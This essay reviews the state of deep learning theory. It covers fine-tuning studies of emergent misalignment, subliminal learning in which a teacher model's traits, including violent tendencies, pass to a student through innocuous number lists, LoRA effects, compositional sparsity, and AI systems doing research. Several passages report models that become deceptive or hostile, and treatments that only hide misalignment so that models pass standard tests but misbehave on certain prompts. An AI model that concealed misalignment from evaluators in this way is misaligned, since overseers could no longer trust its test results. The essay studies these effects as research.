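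Their case against the persona account is weaker. They told ordinary models to act evil and found an average correlation between distance and malice of only −0.08, which they take as proof that fine-tuning does something different. But that average combines −0.66 for one model with +0.69 for another. In the first model, the evil instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. The two accounts may also be compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen a persona most on prompts that resemble the training data.

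The size of the effect is uncertain too. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on unusual but harmless aesthetic preferences. Of its 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9 percent) counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0 percent in another team's experiment with bad code. Either training on unusual tastes is surprisingly dangerous, or the usual test also counts answers that aren't malicious as misaligned.

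The cure may also be less impressive than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 good examples fully reversed the effect of training on insecure code. Rao and colleagues cured a smaller model with about 40 examples of safe financial advice, and further training on bad advice then had no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again.

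In November 2026, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues wrote in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that nobody could test the rival explanations against one another, because each rested on different models, data and training methods. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets with one procedure and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed, so the effect is real. But models with almost the same overall rate of bad behaviour could misbehave in quite different ways. A theory that predicts only the overall rate would miss much of what a developer needs to know.

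### Cats in the numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an odder effect in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards outputs containing anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then train a "student" copy of the same model on 10,000 of these lists, without showing it the instruction. The student becomes much more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

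Harmful traits can pass in the same way. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that models picked up violent tendencies from data with no reference to violence, so checking every training example for bad content would find nothing. This is worrying because companies often train models on the output of other models.

Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem to explain it. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and a little training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs now differ by about J·Δ, where J lists the slopes of the output with respect to each weight, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. One step of gradient descent that makes the student imitate the teacher changes its weights by

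student's change = η × (J·Δ) × J

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is then

(student's change)·Δ = η × (J·Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's overall change, whatever the input. For example, if J is (1, 2) and Δ is (0.3, −0.1), the outputs differ by 0.1. With η = 1, the student's weights change by (0.1, 0.2), and the overlap is 0.03 − 0.02, or 0.01. If the teacher's change came from a gradient descent step towards loving cats, a small enough imitation step can't make the student love them less.

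The theorem fits the important finding that the effect disappears when teacher and student come from different base models. However, it establishes the overall direction of the student's change but not its size. In the example, one of the student's two weights moves the wrong way, and the overlap could be far too small to affect any answer. The proof also assumes that the teacher got its trait from training, but in the cat experiment the trait came from an instruction, and the teacher's weights never changed.

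Nief and colleagues found that the amount depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. They used LoRA, a popular shortcut that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to each grid of them. The addition is the product of two thin grids, whose width, called the rank, limits how complex a change the addition can make. For a 4,096 × 4,096 grid, rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

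The original Qwen model named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the student named them in 9.1 percent of answers at rank 4, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights. The team thinks that at intermediate ranks the model has enough capacity to imitate the numbers but not enough to keep them separate from the animal.

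The effect also required giving the student the same background instruction in training and testing. Qwen's standard instruction begins with a statement that the model is Qwen. Without that instruction, the rate fell from 50.4 percent to 12.9 percent. Switching on the trained additions only while the model processed the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect.

Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning a fragile artefact. The evidence for fragility is good, and the theorem doesn't predict any of it. But LoRA is one of the most common ways to fine-tune a model, so an artefact of LoRA can still cause trouble. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's commercial models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them.

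### Can a general theory check a particular model?

Simon and colleagues argue that governments will probably have to regulate AI and will find it hard to regulate something that nobody can clearly describe. They hope a theory would identify the variables that matter. They also think humans must keep some oversight of AI systems unless they are willing to let the systems police themselves, and that this oversight requires a theory people can understand.

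Critics reply that learning mechanics is the wrong kind of theory for this purpose. It describes averages over many weights and examples, and is not meant to identify the methods a particular network has learned. But an auditor wants to know whether a particular model will deceive its users. Simon and colleagues partly accept this, and rely on interpretability to connect their theory with a model's behaviour.

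Emergent misalignment supports the critics' view that experimenters, rather than theorists, find problems. No theory of training predicted it, and Betley's team found it by asking a model questions. The useful tools so far have also been specific to particular models. One of them, the toxic persona feature, sometimes became more active before Wang and colleagues' ordinary tests detected any misalignment.

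But tests of a single model have a serious weakness, because they can miss behaviour that only some prompts bring out. A tester who left out Qwen's standard instruction would have seen little sign of the student's love of wolves. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some treatments for emergent misalignment only hide it, so that a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its bad training data. To choose the right prompts, testers need some idea of how training ties behaviour to context, which is a general question about learning.

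A theory of metal fatigue can't show whether a particular bridge has a crack, but engineers use it to decide where to look and how often. A theory of fine-tuning could help AI developers in a similar way. Wang and colleagues found that the amount of misalignment depends on the share of wrong answers in the training data. If theorists could calculate the share at which misalignment appears in a new model, developers would know how thoroughly to clean their data. The safety argument therefore supports studying how traits spread during training. It gives little reason to expect proof that any one model is safe, or to work on double descent.

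### When an anomaly merits work

These cases suggest some signs that a surprising result deserves a theorist's time:

1. It survives a different scoring method, another family of models and a test newer than the model.
2. It disappears in a matched control, such as training on good answers to the same prompts.
3. It occurs in systems people use, or it contradicts a theory that people rely on.
4. Rival explanations predict different results in an experiment that someone can afford to run.
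5. A correct explanation would change what somebody does, such as how a developer screens training data.

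## Is a general theory of deep learning possible, and will AI find it first?

Even if theorists explained every anomaly worth explaining, the explanations might not form a general theory. Simon and colleagues expect that they will. Their April 2026 paper has fourteen authors, some of whom produced results that its argument relies on, including the neural tangent kernel, the edge of stability and the skills theory of scaling laws. *Quick Paper Review*, an assessment on the forum LessWrong, calls the paper more of a manifesto than a neutral survey. The reviewer thinks this is reasonable because nearly everyone else is pessimistic about theory, including the engineers who build AI systems and some academics who used to work on theory.

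### Averages instead of guarantees

Simon and colleagues want to use the rule that updates a network's weights to calculate how the loss falls, what the hidden layers come to represent, and how well the trained network performs on new data. Their theory would describe averages over many weights and examples, much as the gas laws describe a gas without tracking individual molecules. They accept that it might fail for very small or specially built networks, which a worst-case guarantee would have to cover.

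They compare the study of hyperparameters to an engineer's use of the Reynolds number, which indicates whether a fluid will flow smoothly through a pipe:

Reynolds number = density × speed × pipe diameter / viscosity

The Reynolds number is about 20,000 for water moving at one metre per second through a two-centimetre pipe, and about 1,000 at five centimetres per second. Flow is usually smooth below about 2,000 and turbulent above about 4,000. An engineer can't calculate the path of the turbulent water, but can predict that the flow will be turbulent. Neural networks have a similar boundary, the edge of stability, where sharpness reaches 2 divided by the learning rate.

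Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, including deep linear ones.
2. Networks become easier to describe as their width or depth approaches infinity.
3. Simple formulas fit some large-scale measurements, such as the loss and the sharpness.
4. Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training, as μP does for width and learning rate.
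5. Networks with different designs and data often end up alike.

Neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020, is another example of the third. Late in training, a classifier's last hidden layer puts all the training pictures of one class close to a single point, and the points for different classes are equally far apart. With three classes the points form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron. Theorists later showed that this arrangement minimises the usual classification loss when there is a little weight decay.

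The fifth and most surprising line of evidence is that as language models get better at predicting text, their internal representations become more like those of image models. If very different systems share a behaviour, its cause should lie in the few things they have in common, which would make it easier to find. But Simon and colleagues cite 2026 research showing that the resemblance depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

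The reviewer thinks the paper makes a better case that there will be some theory than that the theory will be broad or useful. That seems right, because the successful partial theories don't yet fit together. The central flow predicts the path of training but takes the loss as given, while Cagnetta and colleagues' theory predicts how loss falls with more text but has little to do with gradient descent.

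### Is a real network a rough copy of an infinite one?

Much of the programme depends on the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that practical networks approximate infinitely large ones. Under the hypothesis, a network's width and depth are like the number of segments into which a program divides a metal bar to calculate how heat spreads along it. More segments make the answer more accurate, and the only reason to use fewer is to save computing time. Microsoft's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* makes a similar comparison with fluid dynamics, which treats a fluid as continuous and ignores its atoms.

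A benefit of finite size would refute the hypothesis only if nothing else could provide the same benefit. Suppose narrow networks regularly did better on new data than wide ones. A defender could reply that narrowness discourages overfitting, and that some penalty on the wide network's weights would do the same. Researchers would have to try every plausible substitute before they could seriously doubt the hypothesis, so it is hard to refute in practice. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely.

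It is also unclear which infinite network a real one approximates. In a residual network with 100 layers, a designer can multiply each layer's contribution by 0.01 or by 0.1. With the smaller factor, the contributions have to point in similar directions to add up to much, and as depth grows the signal changes smoothly from layer to layer. With the larger factor, they can point in random directions and partly cancel, and the signal changes erratically. Transformers built in these two ways reach different solutions, and theorists don't know which infinite-depth limit matters more.

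Width and data cause a similar difficulty. With a fixed training set, an infinitely wide network can fit every example, so the theory can't produce a law for how loss falls with size. To get one, theorists have to let the model and the data grow together. The Kempner Institute's *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* notes that researchers know less about that case.

When the paper came out, the AI company Imbue, which supports this research, argued that infinite-width approximations had become meaningful because networks now have widths of around 10,000. The μP experiments suggest that the width needed depends on the quantity being approximated. At width 256, the best learning rate was already close to its large-width value, but the loss was still far from its own.

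### Decades without a theory

Good researchers have been looking for a theory of neural networks since long before Breiman listed his questions in 1995. Simon and colleagues reply that the most interesting systems are only a few years old, that physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have joined the search, and that major sciences usually took several decades or more to develop.

These points are true, but supporters of almost any unsuccessful programme could make similar ones. A better reply is that theory now produces a different kind of result. Breiman had no theory that could follow a network's weights through thousands of steps or predict the slope of a learning curve within its margin of error.

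Simon and colleagues also list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade, including why sharpness rises, what makes an optimiser good and whether training favours simple functions. If most of these are still open in 2036, the objection will be much stronger.

### Too complicated to calculate

A language model contains attention, normalisation and many nonlinear layers, and it trains on trillions of tokens. The networks that theorists can solve have almost none of these features. Simon and colleagues agree that working up to language models will be slow, but expect partial theories to be useful before then. They also say that finding the right basic objects can help people who work at a higher level, as the discovery of atoms helped chemists and biologists.

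The main obstacle is that the two standard simplifications each remove an essential ability. Deep linear networks can't learn curved functions, and networks in the neural tangent kernel limit can't learn new features. A few solvable models avoid both problems. *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network* (Mainali, 2026) explains one by Rubin and collaborators, which has two trainable layers and a task whose answer depends on a single direction in the data. At first the hidden weights have no preferred direction. At a critical point, some of them align with the direction that determines the answer, and the network's performance on new data changes abruptly. The network can learn the easy linear part of the task first and then use it to learn a harder cubic part.

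This is progress, but the calculation describes a Bayesian learner that has finished learning, and a network trained by gradient descent may behave differently. Mainali writes that there is still no general theory of which features a nonlinear network learns.

### Is the answer in the data?

Some researchers think theorists should be studying the data rather than the network. Their argument starts from the "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose each example consists of three yes-or-no facts, so there are eight possible examples, and a learner has seen the yes-or-no labels of six. The other two can be labelled in four ways. Averaged over all four, every method of guessing gets one of the two right. A method can do better only if some labellings are more likely than others, so a network that generalises must be exploiting regularities in real data.

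A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* went further, arguing that deep learning theory is already impressive and that its failure to connect with the best language models is evidence that the missing complexity is in the data. The commenter compared this to physics, where almost any substance behaves like a gas under the right conditions, but the strength of a piece of metal can depend on the details of that piece. On this view, the successes of deep learning theory are mostly like the gas example, where the details matter little.

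The reviewer was not persuaded, because theorists had sophisticated mathematics in 2016 too, and it turned out to be even less relevant. The random-label experiments of that year had already shown that a theory of generalisation must account for what the network is learning. The reviewer also pointed out that toy models of superposition had led, without any of the heavier mathematics, to sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading company uses. Finally, the no-free-lunch argument applies to learners as well as data, since even good training data won't make every learner generalise.

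Simon and colleagues say the field needs a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it, and the experiments support this view. Small Inception did far better than a plain network trained on the same photographs, so the architecture must matter. The data must matter too, since Cagnetta and colleagues predicted learning curves from statistics of the text.

The theory of data is probably the less developed half. The commenter pointed out that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine. Yet nobody knows a principled way to work this out from the three tasks' loss functions.

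### Functions built from small steps

Compositional sparsity is one proposal for what real tasks have in common. Danhofer and colleagues argue that any theory of deep learning must include it. A function is compositionally sparse if someone can calculate it in a reasonable number of steps, each of which uses only a few numbers. For example,

(a × b + c × d) × e

has five inputs, but no step needs more than two. First multiply a by b and c by d, then add the results, then multiply by e.

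A deep network can copy this arrangement, with early layers handling the first steps and later layers combining the results. A network with one hidden layer has to deal with all five inputs at once. According to a theorem that Danhofer and colleagues cite, approximating a function of d inputs to within an error of ε can take about ε⁻ᵈ parameters with one hidden layer, but only about d × ε⁻² with a deep network that matches the function's structure. For an error of 0.1, and ignoring constants, the numbers are:

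| Inputs | One hidden layer | Matching deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 500 |
| 20 | 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 | 2,000 |

This would explain why depth helps. Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. Roughly, any efficient program can be turned into a circuit with a manageable number of simple logic gates, each with only a few inputs.

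This result is so general that it also covers functions that are hard to learn. An encryption program with a fixed secret key runs quickly, so it is compositionally sparse, but a good cipher is designed so that nobody can learn to imitate it from examples. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite a 1986 theorem by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, which shows that if some functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, as cryptographers believe, then no efficient method can learn every function that a small circuit can calculate. Compositional sparsity therefore explains why a good network exists, but not why gradient descent finds it.

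A further property must separate the tasks that networks can learn from ciphers. One candidate is a staircase of easier tasks. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. No single input or pair gives any hint about the answer, so a learner may have to search among 161,700 possible triples. Now suppose the answer is

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The first input is now correlated with the output on its own. Once the network has found it, the second is easier to find, and then the third. Researchers have proved that gradient descent can learn staircases like this efficiently in specially designed networks.

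Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that written reasoning does something similar for language models. A worked solution shows the intermediate results, so the model can learn each small step separately. They also think convolutional networks succeed because each detector looks at a small patch, not because the network reuses the same detectors everywhere. Researchers could test this by giving every position its own small detectors and checking how much of the advantage remains.

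Compositional sparsity looks more like a missing part of learning mechanics than a replacement for it. Danhofer and colleagues want the theory to begin with the structure of tasks, while Simon and colleagues begin with training. But even if a task can be broken into small steps, a theory of training is still needed to explain whether gradient descent can find those steps by itself, and which steps it finds when several arrangements would work.

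### Is there a short explanation to find?

The LessWrong reviewer asked the commenter why anyone should assume that a theory of data will succeed, even if theories of the learning process have failed. There may be no adequate explanation of either kind.

Simon and colleagues reply to this only indirectly. They argue that the loss of large models is so predictable that it must have a simple cause, and they take the resemblance between different networks as a further sign of one. These regularities are good evidence for a short theory of averages, but weaker evidence for a short account of everything a model does. A language model has learned the capitals of countries, the plots of novels and the quirks of programming languages. A complete description would have to include these facts, because no principle of learning implies them.

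Training could have a short explanation even though the trained network does not, just as the theory of evolution is much shorter than a description of the animals that evolved. Simon and colleagues also compare training to evolution when they say that a network's mechanisms may make most sense in light of the training that produced them.

The reviewer accepts that learning mechanics might explain important aspects of deep learning, but argues that a theory omitting what a particular network has learned is not a theory of deep learning as a whole, despite the paper's title.

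The addition network shows roughly how far such a theory might go. Theorists can explain why a network that does addition would use circles, but someone still has to examine the trained network to find out which circles it uses.

### Leaving it to AI

Simon and colleagues also respond to a newer objection that theory isn't worth working on because AI will understand itself before people do. They reply that theory is already useful, that AI is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly and on its own, and that people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems. The reviewer finds this their weakest response, mainly because of doubts about how useful theory has been.

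Their second point has become harder to defend since April. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, and most computer scientists believed every method must take exponential time. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had also found, with no human input, the core of a faster algorithm.

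The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of outside experts accepted it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues added that the proof lacked proper credit for the earlier human work it depends on.

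These results show that AI can settle questions that specialists could not settle for decades, so difficult mathematics alone is no longer a reason to expect people to find a general theory of deep learning before AI does. The refutation also matters to learning theory because it removes support from many proofs that other problems are hard. The theorem about ciphers is unaffected, because it requires only functions that take more than polynomial time to reverse, a weaker requirement than exponential time.

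In both cases, however, people had already stated exactly what was to be proved, and much of deep learning theory isn't at that stage. Learning theorists are evidently using AI, since Telgarsky thanks three AI models along with eleven named colleagues in *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*. But the first open problem in these slides is to find the exact conditions under which gradient descent learns features, and somebody has to decide what counts as a feature before an AI can prove an answer.

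### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

A theory of deep learning also needs experiments, and AI has become good at designing some kinds. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data, to 20 models and 24 human experts. The models and experts described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI did all the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one AI chip.

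Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing each model needed to match the best expert. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

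This is strong evidence that AI can speed up research once someone has chosen the problem and a way to score the answer. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately used tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, but many questions in deep learning theory have neither.

Evidence about choosing problems is less favourable to AI. In TASTE, a test by Anthropic, models predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Human researchers agree with the test's answers an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. However, experts can agree on a bad project, and TASTE doesn't measure whether the preferred proposals would have worked.

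Models also did worse on less tidy work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Those are serious faults in a theorist, but they may not last. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models averaged 65 percent, and by mid-November Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent.

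### A proof and an explanation

A proof establishes that a statement is true, and a computer can check every step. An explanation should also let a person work out what would happen if something changed. Suppose an AI proved, in a million steps that nobody could follow, that the loss of a certain kind of transformer falls with an exponent of 1/3. An engineer could rely on the result for that kind of transformer but would not know whether it held for a new design. Cagnetta and colleagues' three-step argument proves much less, but a reader can see from it that a model unable to use long contexts should depart from the prediction.

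Checking a proof by computer also doesn't establish that the theorem describes the problem we care about. For example, some correct theorems about the simplex method assumed random errors unlike anything in real problems.

Still, an AI proof can be the start of an explanation. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's computer-checked one. Once people know that a statement is true, they can look for the reason without worrying that they are wasting their time. AI may also get better at explaining its own results, though neither a proof checker nor TasteVal would measure whether it had succeeded.

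AI will probably make the fastest progress on the open problems whose answers are easiest to score. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems, one of which is to predict scaling exponents before training. An AI could propose a formula, test it on small models and find out within days whether it was right. Another problem is to define the features that networks learn. An AI would have no number to improve there, and a definition succeeds only if researchers find that it helps them understand networks they haven't yet examined.
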